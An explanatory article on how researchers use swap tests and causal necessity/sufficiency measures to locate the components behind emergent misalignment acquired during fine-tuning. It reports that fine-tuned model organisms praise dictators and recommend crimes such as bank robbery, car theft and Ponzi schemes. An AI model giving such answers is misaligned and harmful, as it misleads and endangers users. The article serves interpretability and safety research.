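# Necessary and sufficient components of misbehavior that language models acquire in fine-tuning

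## Acquired misbehavior and the two swap tests

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model on a smaller, usually narrower set of examples. It can give the model a new misbehavior, such as harmful answers on subjects the examples didn't cover. To find out which parts of the network are responsible for the change, researchers swap parts between the original and fine-tuned models and see how this affects the answers.

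Often the swap works in only one direction. In *Representational Inertia*, Sharma and Trivedi (2026) studied a 28-layer model that was fine-tuned on bad medical advice and gave misaligned answers to general questions 35% of the time. Replacing the output of its first ten layers with the original model's reduced the rate to 4%. The reverse swap, with fine-tuned layers first and original layers after them, made the original model misaligned only when most of the layers came from the fine-tuned model.

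In such a comparison, the *base model* is the original model just before the fine-tuning under study. It is usually a chat model that has already had instruction and safety training, though much of the literature uses "base" only for models that have been pretrained and not trained further.

### Emergent misalignment and its test models

Most of these experiments concern *emergent misalignment*, broad misbehavior that follows fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025, and *Nature* published the work in 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The resulting model praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the rates of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions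 and 6% on 48 questions that Betley's team had fixed in advance. As a control, the team also trained on the same vulnerable code presented as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the code by itself does not explain the effect.

Training on code isn't necessary for broad misalignment either. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and several other subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Every set of wrong advice produced broad misalignment, but correct advice on the same subjects did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

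Outsiders cannot swap parts in GPT-4o, because OpenAI does not release its weights. Training on insecure code misaligns open models less readily. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only two of the 12 open models trained on it, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The misalignment appeared late in training, after the models had nearly mastered the coding task. The misaligned answers that insecure code produces are also often incoherent, and *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the later advice datasets as a response to that problem.

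The swap experiments repeatedly use three of those datasets, which Edward Turner and colleagues released in 2025: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations about extreme sports. Researchers call the small models produced by such training "model organisms", by analogy with the fruit flies and mice that biologists study. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), one such model trained on the extreme-sports advice recommended car theft and drug dealing to someone who wanted to make money quickly. Another, trained on the financial advice, proposed absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

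The effect is strong enough to study even in models with three billion parameters. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained one model of that size on each dataset and tested each model on 168 prompts outside its training subject. The misalignment rates were 26.8% for the medical model, 34.5% for the financial model and 27.3% for the sports model.

A second language model, the *judge*, scores each answer. It receives the question and the answer and returns an alignment score and a coherence score, each between 0 and 100. In the prompts that *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reprints, an alignment score of 0 means "completely misaligned with human values", and a coherence score of 0 means a nonsensical or irrelevant answer. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment is below 30 and its coherence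 is above 50. The coherence threshold matters here because it excludes the gibberish that a botched swap produces.

Research groups define the misbehavior rate differently. Haseeb and Tahir require a coherence of at least 70. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), the judge can also label an answer as code or as a refusal, which excludes it from the rate. Wang and colleagues count only malicious intent and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts, so a wish for more power does not qualify. Training runs also differ. Sharma and Trivedi measured 35% in a medical-advice version of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, measured 7.2% in a medical-advice version that they trained themselves. Rates can therefore be usefully compared between conditions of the same experiment, but comparisons between papers mean very little.

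### The parts of a transformer

These models are all transformers. A transformer splits text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of *layers*, and each layer adds something to them. The running sum at each token's position is the *residual stream*. In the notation of Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, layer $l$ updates it in two steps:

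$$Z'_l = Z_{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(Z_{l-1}))$$

$$Z_l = Z'_l + \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(Z'_l))$$

$Z$ holds the vectors for all positions, and Norm rescales them. The plus signs mean that every part adds its output to one shared stream, so an experimenter can conveniently swap one part's contribution for another.

The first step, attention, consists of separate *attention heads*, 16 per layer in the models of Haseeb and Tahir. A head moves information between positions. It compares the current token's "query" vector with the "key" vectors of the tokens so far, then adds a weighted mix of those tokens' "value" vectors to the stream. The second step, the *MLP* (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. Each of its thousands of neurons adds its own fixed vector to the stream, scaled by how active the neuron is.

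A model writes its answer one token at a time. To avoid repeating work, it stores the keys and values of the tokens it has already processed in the *key-value cache*. Earlier tokens influence later ones through these stored vectors, so replacing the cache changes the model's representation of the prompt and leaves its weights alone. Experimenters also work with *directions*, single vectors that they add to the residual stream or remove from it. One common recipe for a direction is the average difference between the activations for misaligned and for aligned answers. ("Activations" is the general word for the values a network computes while it runs, as opposed to its weights, which stay fixed.)

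Researchers usually make the test models with *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weight matrices and trains a small addition to each, the product of two thin matrices. For a 2,000 by 2,000 matrix, a rank-32 addition has 128,000 trainable numbers, compared with 4 million in the full matrix. Haseeb and Tahir used rank 32 on the attention and MLP matrices, and trained their medical model with only 397 updates. Removing the additions restores the base model exactly.

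### Why the two models can exchange parts

Fine-tuning does not change the architecture, the tokenizer, the width of the vectors or the number of layers. Head 4 of layer 21 therefore exists in both models and produces vectors of the same length. This makes a swap possible, but Sharma and Trivedi point out that the hybrid could just as well produce nonsense, because nothing in fine-tuning trains the later layers to process the base model's vectors.

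Fine-tuning mostly does not create new mechanisms. Early evidence comes from a harmless skill, keeping track of which object is in which box. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) identified 72 attention heads that do this in Llama-7B. On their own, the same heads reached 88 to 97% of the full accuracy of three fine-tuned versions, including one trained with LoRA and one in which training had changed all the weights. Copying activations of these heads from the fine-tuned models into the base model improved its performance, so the base model could use them.

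The medical-advice model provides more direct evidence that the content of the vectors matters. Sharma and Trivedi replaced the base model's contribution with random noise of the same size as the difference between the two models. Misalignment stayed between 23 and 39% at every layer, whereas the real base activations had cut it to 4% at layer 10.

However, a fine-tuned model does not always work well with its base model's activations. When the pretrained Llama-2-7B supplied activations to its chat version beyond about 30% of the depth, roughly half of the answers were degenerate. Loos and Eberle found a similar problem in models that had learned to convert English requests into a formal notation. When these models used the base model's cache for the whole text, 17 to 41% of the outputs collapsed into repetition.

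### The restoration test and the transplant test

The *restoration test* puts the base model's version of a component into the fine-tuned model and checks whether the misbehavior goes away. It tests necessity. In its usual form it runs as follows:

1. Both models answer the same questions, and the judge scores the answers. The difference between the two rates is the acquired misbehavior.
2. The base model processes a prompt, and the experimenter saves the value of the chosen component, for instance the output of one head at every token.
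3. The fine-tuned model processes the same prompt. The experimenter overwrites its value for that component with the saved one and lets the fine-tuned model compute the rest.
4. The two models go on side by side while the answer grows, both processing the same text so far, and the overwriting continues at each new token. (Some experiments overwrite the prompt only.)
5. The judge scores the new answers. If the rate has dropped toward that of the base model, the fine-tuned version of the component was necessary for the misbehavior.

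The *transplant test* reverses the roles by putting a component of the fine-tuned model into the base model. If the misbehavior appears, the fine-tuned component is sufficient to produce it. Such a transplant succeeded when Loos and Eberle let a base model generate text using the complete key-value cache of its medical-advice version. The base model then gave misaligned answers 4.8% of the time, compared with 7.2% for the fine-tuned model and 0% for the base model alone.

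Both tests need a control, in which the experimenter makes the same kind of swap with the same number of randomly chosen components in similar positions. Any large disturbance can change a model's answers, so only an effect larger than the control's is evidence that the tested components matter.

A swap test can copy either activations or weights between models, and the choice affects what a result means. Sun and colleagues swap weights, so a transplanted head works on the output of the base model's earlier layers. A copied activation, however, already reflects everything the donor's earlier layers did. The swap at layer 10 in the opening example is the extreme case, because copying the entire residual stream at that depth amounts to building a hybrid out of base layers 1 to 10 and fine-tuned layers 11 to 28.

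### Noising and denoising

Swapping activations between models is a variant of *activation patching*, which ordinarily uses one model and two prompts. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves an internal value, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces the matching value with the saved one. If the answer shifts from Rome toward Paris, that part of the network handles the landmark. Prakash and colleagues introduced the variant with one prompt and two models.

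Ordinary patching also has two directions. It uses a "clean" run, in which the model shows the behavior under study, and a "corrupted" run. *Noising* copies values from the corrupted run into the clean one and tests whether the overwritten values were necessary to maintain the behavior. *Denoising* copies values from the clean run into the corrupted one and tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behavior. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

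In model swaps, whether a test counts as noising or denoising depends on which behavior is being explained. If it is the misbehavior, the fine-tuned model is the "clean" run and the restoration test is noising. If it is the good behavior, the base model is the clean run and the same test is denoising.

| Experiment | Described by the misbehavior | Described by the good behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Restoration test (base part into fine-tuned model) | Noising: the fine-tuned part is necessary for the misbehavior | Denoising: the base part is sufficient to bring good behavior back |
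| Transplant test (fine-tuned part into base model) | Denoising: the fine-tuned part is sufficient for the misbehavior | Noising: the base part is necessary to keep good behavior |

Each row describes a single experiment in two ways, which is easy to miss when a write-up uses both "necessary" and "sufficient". Sharma and Trivedi, for example, ask whether the base model's representation is sufficient to return a fine-tuned model to its old behavior. If it is, the fine-tuned representation was necessary for the new behavior. That result doesn't show whether the fine-tuned representation could produce the new behavior in the base model, so they also ran the reverse swap. The word "restoration" can also mislead. Haseeb and Tahir, like Sun and colleagues, use it for the effect of putting a fine-tuned part into the base model, which is a transplant.

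The two descriptions in a row are also not equivalent when answers are neither good nor bad. When Sharma and Trivedi gave the medical-advice model activations from an unrelated text, it produced no coherent answers. Its misaligned answers disappeared, as they would after a successful restoration, but good behavior did not return. A drop in the misalignment rate therefore counts as a successful restoration only if the answers are still coherent.

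## Scoring necessity and sufficiency

Both swap tests build a hybrid of the two models and measure how often it misbehaves, so one function can describe the results of both. Let $A$ be the set of components in which the two models differ. Let $v(T)$ be the misbehavior rate when the components in the set $T$ come from the fine-tuned model and the rest come from the base model. Then $v(A)$ is the fine-tuned model's rate, $v(\emptyset)$ is the base model's rate, and $v(A) - v(\emptyset)$ is the acquired misbehavior.

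Take a component, or a group of components, $S$. The restoration test measures $v(A \setminus S)$, where $A \setminus S$ means everything in $A$ except $S$. The transplant test measures $v(S)$. Dividing each change by the acquired misbehavior gives a necessity score $N$ and a sufficiency score $F$:

$$N(S) = \frac{v(A) - v(A \setminus S)}{v(A) - v(\emptyset)} \qquad F(S) = \frac{v(S) - v(\emptyset)}{v(A) - v(\emptyset)}$$

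Restoring $S$ removes all of the acquired misbehavior if $N(S) = 1$, and transplanting $S$ reproduces all of it if $F(S) = 1$. The complete key-value cache that Loos and Eberle transplanted into a base model has a sufficiency score of 0.67 (4.8% against the fine-tuned model's 7.2%).

The scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Haseeb and Tahir replaced five selected attention heads in their financial-advice model with the base model's versions, and the misalignment rate fell from 50.7% to 12.5%. Replacing randomly chosen heads instead raised the average rate to 55.3%. If the base model's rate is zero, the necessity scores are 0.75 for the selected heads and −0.09 for the random ones. The scores are also more sensitive to measurement error when the denominator is small. With 7.2 points of acquired misbehavior, an error of one point in $v(S)$ changes $F(S)$ by 0.14.

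Sun and colleagues instead compute the recovered share for each prompt and then average the shares. This suits their outcome, a continuous measure of how closely an internal state of the network matches a target direction. With a yes-or-no outcome, the share would be undefined on every prompt where the two models behave alike. Even with a continuous outcome, dividing by the gap between the models can produce a very large share when they barely differ on a prompt. Haseeb and Tahir therefore report such shares only for prompts with a gap of at least 0.001.

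### Restoring one part is transplanting the rest

The two scores are more closely related than they look. Restoring $S$ in the fine-tuned model creates a hybrid with a base $S$ and a fine-tuned everything else. Transplanting everything except $S$ into the base model creates the same hybrid. In symbols:

$$F(A \setminus S) = \frac{v(A \setminus S) - v(\emptyset)}{v(A) - v(\emptyset)} = 1 - \frac{v(A) - v(A \setminus S)}{v(A) - v(\emptyset)} = 1 - N(S)$$

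Exchanging the roles of $S$ and $A \setminus S$ gives the same identity in its other form:

$$F(S) = 1 - N(A \setminus S)$$

This identity helps explain how a set of components can be necessary but not sufficient. Suppose that $N(S) = 0.9$ and $F(S) = 0.1$. By the identity, the rest of the network also has a necessity score of 0.9. The failed transplant therefore shows that something outside $S$ is needed too, and it doesn't cast doubt on the restoration result.

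The gap between the two scores has a meaning of its own:

$$N(S) - F(S) = \frac{v(A) - v(A \setminus S) - v(S) + v(\emptyset)}{v(A) - v(\emptyset)}$$

Statisticians call the numerator an interaction. It is zero when the contributions of $S$ and the rest are additive, positive when each depends on the other, and negative when each can substitute for the other.

Loos and Eberle's experiments illustrate the identity with only two parts, the key-value cache and the weights that write the answer. They classify behaviors by whether the fine-tuned cache is sufficient to produce the behavior in the base model and whether the fine-tuned model relies on that cache. In a version of Llama, step-by-step reasoning appeared when the base model was given the fine-tuned cache, and it persisted when the fine-tuned model was given the base cache. They label this case "cache and weights each suffice". They didn't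 need to transplant the weights separately to show that the weights suffice, because giving the fine-tuned model a base cache already combines fine-tuned weights with a base cache.

Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, use the identity as a test of necessity. They taught four language models invented facts about films, such as which actors starred together, and then inserted the fine-tuned weights into the original models at selected token positions. Using them only at the first actor's name and at the last token before the answer nearly restored the fine-tuned model's accuracy. To test whether these positions were also necessary, they used fine-tuned weights at every position except these two, and accuracy was close to zero. When they used fine-tuned weights everywhere except at the last token, three of the models again scored near zero, but GPT2-XL did much better,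 so the last position was less necessary in that model.

$F(j)$ measures what a single component $j$ adds when all other components are base, and $N(j)$ measures what it adds when they are all fine-tuned. One could also add $j$ to a background that mixes base and fine-tuned components. With the 368 heads that Haseeb and Tahir ranked, there are $2^{367}$ possible backgrounds for each head, including the all-base and all-fine-tuned ones. The Shapley value, a measure from game theory often used to explain predictions, is a weighted average of what $j$ adds across all backgrounds. It gives each of the two extreme backgrounds a weight of $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of components.

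Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, prove that the function used to compute Shapley values measures sufficiency. In their setting, it gives the probability that fixing some of a model's inputs is enough to preserve its prediction. A Shapley value is therefore the average amount a component adds to the sufficiency of a random group, and they argue that particular groups are more informative than this average. That seems right for a swap experiment, because an average of 0.5 could come from a component that always contributes half the effect or from one that contributes all of it in half of the backgrounds and nothing in the rest.

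### Swapped weights and swapped activations

For swapped weights the identity is exact as long as $A$ contains every weight that training changed, because both descriptions then specify the same weights for the same network. Sun and colleagues, for example, swap only the query and output matrices of each attention head, because in many models several heads share their keys and values. Swapping all of their heads and neurons would therefore still leave some fine-tuned weights in place. Those weights have to count as one more component, or the scores of $S$ and "the rest" will not satisfy the identity.

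The identity can fail for swapped activations, because a saved activation already contains the effects of the donor's earlier layers. For example, a network might have two components in a row. The first writes a flag, which is 1 in the fine-tuned model and 0 in the base model. The second copies the flag to the output, where 1 means misbehavior. Fine-tuning changed only the first component.

| Score | Swapped weights | Swapped activations |
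|---|---|---|
| Necessity of the flag writer | 1 | 1 |
| Sufficiency of the flag writer | 1 | 1 |
| Necessity of the copier | 0 | 1 |
| Sufficiency of the copier | 0 | 1 |

With weights, the copier's sufficiency (0) equals one minus the flag writer's necessity (1), as it should. With activations, the copier's sufficiency is 1. Its saved output contains the flag, so transplanting that output into the base model causes the misbehavior even though the base model's flag is 0. By this test the copier is both necessary and sufficient, although training did not change it.

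Sun and colleagues proposed weight swaps for this reason. In their study of instruction following, weight transplants identified components in shallow layers, while activation transplants also identified middle-layer heads that gather and route the shallow components' output. Nief and colleagues add that a patched activation overwrites whatever information was flowing through that point, so the experimenter can't tell whether a component extracts something new or passes along an earlier result.

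Activation swaps are still a valid way to show where the signal for the misbehavior passes during a run, whereas weight swaps show which changed weights produce it. But a necessity score from activations doesn't determine what the other components' activations would do in the base model.

The identity holds for one kind of activation swap. Replacing the entire residual stream at every token, as Sharma and Trivedi do, is equivalent to swapping the weights of all layers up to that point. If the base model's rate is zero, their drop from 35% to 4% at layer 10 gives layers 1 to 10 a necessity score of 0.89 and layers 11 to 28 a sufficiency score of 0.11. Sharma and Trivedi warn against reading such a reversal as localization. The relevant change may lie in the early layers, or the later layers may be unable to overcome the base representation they receive. The restoration test can't distinguish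 between these explanations because, by the identity, it measures only what the later layers achieve alone. Measuring what the early layers achieve alone requires transplanting layers 1 to 10.

Activation swaps also correspond to an older idea in statistics. Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, imagines an educational program that raises exam scores, partly by making students do more homework. He calls the share of the gain that would disappear if students in the program did only as much homework as they would without it the necessary component of mediation. The sufficient component is how much students outside the program would gain by doing the homework that the program would have led them to do. If fine-tuning is the program and the model component's activation is the homework, the restoration test measures the necessary component of mediation and the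 transplant test measures the sufficient one. The two are equal in linear models and differ when the program and the homework interact.

Some statisticians define the indirect effect as the total effect minus the direct effect, so the two always add up to the total. Pearl objects that this remainder describes a change in the opposite direction, from treatment back to no treatment. The same objection applies to a paper that runs only restoration tests and reports how much misbehavior its components "produce".

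### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

The scores so far compare rates. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causality, defined related quantities in 1999 for individual cases. Let $x$ mean that a possible cause is present and $y$ that the effect occurs, and let $x'$ and $y'$ mean that they are absent. Write $y_x$ for "the effect would occur if the cause were present" and $y'_{x'}$ for "the effect would not occur if the cause were absent". The definitions, as given by Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, are:

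$$PN = P(y'_{x'} \mid x, y) \qquad PS = P(y_x \mid x', y') \qquad PNS = P(y_x, y'_{x'})$$

The probability of necessity (PN) is the probability, in cases where both the cause and the effect occurred, that the effect would not have occurred without the cause. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the probability, in cases where neither occurred, that the cause would have produced the effect. The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the probability, over all cases, that the effect would occur with the cause and would not occur without it.

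*Does Reasoning Emerge?* (González and Nori, 2024) uses an arithmetic example to show how the probability of necessity (PN) differs from the probability of sufficiency (PS). For the whole numbers from 1 to 400, the cause is divisibility by 3 and the effect is divisibility by 6. A number divisible by 6 would stop being so if it were not divisible by 3, so PN is 1. But making a number divisible by 3 makes it divisible by 6 only if it is even, so PS is 0.5.

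In medicine or law, nobody can observe the same person both with and without the exposure. An experiment yields only two rates: $p_1 = P(y_x)$, how often the effect occurs with the cause, and $p_0 = P(y_{x'})$, how often it occurs without it. These usually leave PNS undetermined. Tian and Pearl show that it must lie in this range:

$$\max(0,\; p_1 - p_0) \;\le\; PNS \;\le\; \min(p_1,\; 1 - p_0)$$

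If nothing influences both who gets the exposure and who shows the effect, as in a randomized trial, dividing these bounds by $p_1$ gives the bounds for PN, and dividing them by $1 - p_0$ gives the bounds for PS. The bounds are sharp, so no one can narrow them without further assumptions. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (Shu and Li, 2026) has since proved sharp bounds for causes and outcomes with any finite number of values, which helps when a judge sorts answers into more than two classes, such as aligned, misaligned and incoherent.

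The further assumption that people usually make is *monotonicity*: the cause never prevents the effect. In a swap experiment, it says that the fine-tuned version of a component never keeps an answer clean that would otherwise have been misaligned. PNS then equals the lower bound, $p_1 - p_0$, and in a randomized setting PN becomes

$$PN = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

This is the necessity score for a base model that never misbehaves. Without monotonicity, the formula gives only a lower bound on PN. Courts have relied on a version of this bound, holding an exposure responsible for a disease when it more than doubles the risk, which means PN must be above one half.

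### What changes when the subject is a network

Pearl's definitions involve switching one cause on and off while everything else about the case stays the same. The two swap tests have different backgrounds, because the rest of the network is fine-tuned in the restoration test and base in the transplant test. A component therefore has a separate PNS for each background. The equation that links PN, PS and PNS in Tian and Pearl's paper holds only within one background, so PN from a restoration test and PS from a transplant test can differ by any amount without contradiction.

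The other change helps the experimenter, who can now observe both outcomes for the same case. Pearl notes that researchers cannot rerun history to measure each subject's response under conditions the subject never experienced. With a language model, the experimenter can save the prompt and the random seed, swap the component and run the model again. The experimenter can then calculate PN, PS and PNS by counting cases, without needing the bounds or monotonicity.

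The saved seed matters because a model normally draws each token at random from a probability distribution. *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (Galhotra and Halpern, 2024) explains that each counterfactual has a single probability if the causal model determines every outcome from the outside influences. If the causal model gives only the probability of each outcome, counterfactuals have a range of possible probabilities unless one adds assumptions about independence. A language model is the second kind when only its token probabilities are known, and the first kind when the random numbers used to draw the tokens are also recorded.

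If an experimenter uses fresh random numbers for every run, PN can seem high even without a swap. For example, the experimenter might run a model twice on each prompt, with no swap, when the model has a 40% chance of misbehaving each time. In 24% of the pairs (0.4 × 0.6), the first answer is misaligned and the second is clean, and in another 24% the order is reversed. PN then seems to be 0.6 (0.24 / 0.4), although only the random numbers changed between runs.

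Reusing the seed removes this problem, but some ways of turning random numbers into tokens leave a subtler one. Suppose a model gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and a swap changes these to 0, 0.5 and 0.5. One common method lays the probabilities end to end from 0 to 1 and picks the token whose segment contains a single random number. The number 0.55 gives B before the swap and C after it, although B and C were equally likely both times. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) instead add separate random noise from a Gumbel distribution to the model's score for every token and choose the highest total. If B wins before the swap, it still wins afterward with the same noise.

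The two methods produce any given token equally often, so measuring rates can't distinguish them, but they give different answers about what would have happened in a particular run. Ravfogel and colleagues justify using Gumbel noise by its simplicity and its long use in models of human choice, and acknowledge that alternatives are possible. Researchers who count individual counterfactuals should therefore state their sampling method. Always taking the most likely token avoids this issue, but then researchers see only one answer per prompt. They should take the same care with the judge, because its randomness can make an unchanged answer look corrected.

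Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, are more skeptical. They argue that counterfactual claims about language models largely cannot be verified without controlled supervision, and that swaps and ablations support only claims about average effects over a set of prompts. This seems too strict for a completely specified swap, because a second run with the same noise directly shows what the model would have written. Their warning is more convincing for claims that go beyond the recorded runs. In their example of a model that complied with a harmful request, one may be able to show that a certain change in the activations would have caused a refusal in that run, but not that the same change would work on other requests.

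### A worked example with 100 prompts

As an invented example, suppose a researcher runs both tests on one group of attention heads by swapping weights. The researcher uses 100 prompts and keeps the random numbers the same before and after each swap. The fine-tuned model misbehaves on 40 prompts and the base model on 2.

| Outcome on a prompt | Restoration test | Transplant test |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehavior before and after the swap | 10 | 2 |
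| Misbehavior before, clean after | 30 | 0 |
| Clean before, misbehavior after | 2 | 4 |
| Clean before and after | 58 | 94 |

Restoration fixes 30 of the 40 bad answers, so PN is 0.75. It also breaks 2 clean answers, which leaves 12 bad answers, a net drop of 28. Someone who knew only the rates of bad answers before and after restoration, 40% and 12%, and assumed monotonicity would calculate a PN of 28/40, or 0.70. The 2 broken answers show that the assumption is false here, since the fine-tuned heads were preventing misbehavior on those prompts. The necessity score is 28/38, or 0.74, where the denominator is the 40 bad answers minus the base model's 2.

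The transplant causes misbehavior on 4 of the 98 prompts on which the base model was clean, so PS is about 0.04. The sufficiency score is 4/38, or about 0.11. PS is lower because it divides by every clean prompt, including many on which even the complete fine-tuned model behaves well. If the fine-tuned model misbehaves on both of the prompts that the base model gets wrong, then transplanting *all* of its components would cause misbehavior on only 38 of the 98, a PS of 0.39. The observed PS is about a tenth of that maximum, which matches the sufficiency score. The sufficiency score is better for judging whether a component accounts for the acquired misbehavior, while PS is more useful for estimating how dangerous the component would be in an otherwise well-behaved model.

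The table also shows the effect of the background. The restoration test, read backwards, starts from the hybrid with base heads and puts the fine-tuned heads in. They spoil 30 of the hybrid's 88 clean answers, a PS of 0.34, but only 4 of 98 in the base model. The heads are identical in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the other components.

The two restoration rates alone show only that PN lies between 0.70 and 1. The swap might have fixed 28 answers and broken none, in which case the remaining misbehavior is a part of the old one that the swap failed to reach. Or it might have fixed all 40 and broken 12 others, in which case the old misbehavior is gone and the swap has caused a new one, possibly by disturbing the network. For the transplant test, the rates of 2% and 6% put PS between 0.04 and 0.06. The range is this narrow when misbehavior is rare, because few cases could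 cancel out.

Paired outcomes also show which prompts change. If the 4 prompts on which the transplant causes misbehavior are among the 40 on which the fine-tuned model misbehaves, the heads plausibly reproduce part of the acquired behavior. If the fine-tuned model behaves well on all 4, the transplant has produced something other than the acquired behavior, and a sufficiency score of 0.11 is too high.

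Counting only prompts on which the fine-tuned model misbehaves and the base model does not builds this check into the measure. *Mediation Analysis for Probabilities of Causation (2024)* similarly divides PNS into a direct and an indirect part, which always add up to the total. Proportions of average effects lack this guarantee because an average effect can be negative. In the example, if the base model's 2 bad prompts are among the 10 that restoration leaves unfixed, 38 prompts count. Restoration fixes 30 of them, or 79%, and the 2 broken answers no longer cancel any of the fixes.

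Side effects of this kind occur in real interventions. Ravfogel and colleagues applied several standard edits to language models, including steering along a direction and changing a stored fact, then regenerated texts with the same sampling noise. An intervention aimed at gender, for instance, also changed completions unrelated to gender.

Published swap experiments seldom give these counts, even when the design would allow it. Haseeb and Tahir used paired seeds for 144 answers per model but reported rates instead. In the financial-advice model, swapping five heads reduced the number of misaligned answers from 73 to 18. The swap must have fixed between 55 and 73 of them, so PN is at least 0.75. In the medical-advice model, the number fell from 56 to 33, so the swap fixed between 23 and all 56 of them, and PN could be anywhere from 0.41 to 1.

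## Why the two tests can disagree

A component's two scores can differ because the two tests put it in different surroundings. For example, suppose that fine-tuning changed only two components, $a$ and $b$, that the base model never misbehaves, and that the fine-tuned model misbehaves on 40% of prompts. The table gives the misbehavior rate of every hybrid under three possible structures, followed by the necessity and sufficiency scores of $a$, which are the same as those of $b$.

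| Structure | $v(\emptyset)$ | $v(\{a\})$ | $v(\{b\})$ | $v(\{a,b\})$ | $N(a)$ | $F(a)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint requirement (AND) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 1 | 0 |
| Redundancy (OR) | 0% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0 | 1 |
| Additive contribution | 0% | 20% | 20% | 40% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the misbehavior requires both components, restoring either one removes all of it, and transplanting either one produces none. If the components are redundant, restoring either one removes none of the misbehavior, and transplanting either one produces all of it. Loos and Eberle found redundancy in step-by-step reasoning, which they could produce with either the fine-tuned cache or the fine-tuned weights. When contributions add, each component contributes 20 points regardless of the other, so the two tests agree. They would still agree if the contributions were unequal, such as 30 points and 10.

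The necessity scores of $a$ and $b$ add up to 2 in the first row, 0 in the second and 1 in the third, so they are not shares of a fixed total.

A joint requirement often arises when one component uses another's output. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that receives both words raises the score of "Prize". Corrupting the head, the neuron or either word breaks the completion. But in a corrupted run, only the neuron's clean activation restores it, because that activation already reflects both words. Swapping activations can therefore make a late component appear sufficient by itself even though it depends on two earlier ones together.

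### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for these structures in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. They sorted the connections between components into AND, OR and ADDER gates, where an ADDER gate sums its inputs. They prove that noising recovers complete AND gates but not complete OR gates, that denoising does the reverse, and that both recover complete ADDER gates.

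A greedy search tries removing one connection at a time and makes the removal permanent if the output barely changes. At an OR gate with two inputs, a noising search removes the first input because the second is enough to activate the gate. It then has to keep the second, so the resulting circuit contains only one of the two inputs, and the search order determines which. A denoising search likewise keeps only one of the two inputs to an AND gate. Faster methods that estimate each connection's effect from gradients can miss every input of such a gate.

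Chen and colleagues therefore ran both kinds of search. They labeled a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and ADDER if both did. To check the labels, they removed one or two inputs of the same component and measured how far the model's output distribution shifted. At AND gates, removing one input shifted the output about as much as removing two. At OR gates, removing one input shifted it little. At ADDER gates, removing two inputs shifted it much more than removing one.

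Their test task was indirect object identification, in which the model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had established what many of the heads do in this task. The inputs to an OR gate almost always came from heads with the same function, while AND gates usually joined heads with different functions. This is expected if OR gates connect interchangeable parts and AND gates connect successive steps.

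The labels depend on how many connections each search keeps. If the noising search keeps more, some ADDER connections appear only in its circuit and look like AND connections, so the team gave both circuits about the same number of connections. The proportions of the three gates also varied with the search method, so the study can't establish how common each gate is.

For the misbehavior, the restoration test is noising, so researchers who rank single components by restoration alone will tend to find components that are jointly required and overlook interchangeable ones. Running both tests on every component helps, but it can still miss some. Suppose that the misbehavior requires $a$ together with either $b$ or $c$. Restoring $b$ changes nothing because $c$ remains, and transplanting $b$ changes nothing because $a$ is missing, so $b$ scores 0 on both tests. The same is true of $c$. Component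 $a$ scores 1 for necessity and 0 for sufficiency, which shows that it needs another component, but neither test on single components identifies $b$ or $c$.

### Thresholds

The same patterns can appear when the components don't interact. Suppose each of three fine-tuned components adds 2 to the model's tendency to misbehave, and the model misbehaves when the total reaches a threshold.

| Threshold | One component: $N$ | One component: $F$ | Two components: $N$ | Two components: $F$ |
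|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only the threshold differs between the rows. At a threshold of 5, the misbehavior requires all three components, so each is necessary but none is sufficient. At a threshold of 2, any one component is enough, so each is sufficient but none is necessary. At a threshold of 4, each component appears irrelevant in both tests when tested alone, but any pair is both necessary and sufficient.

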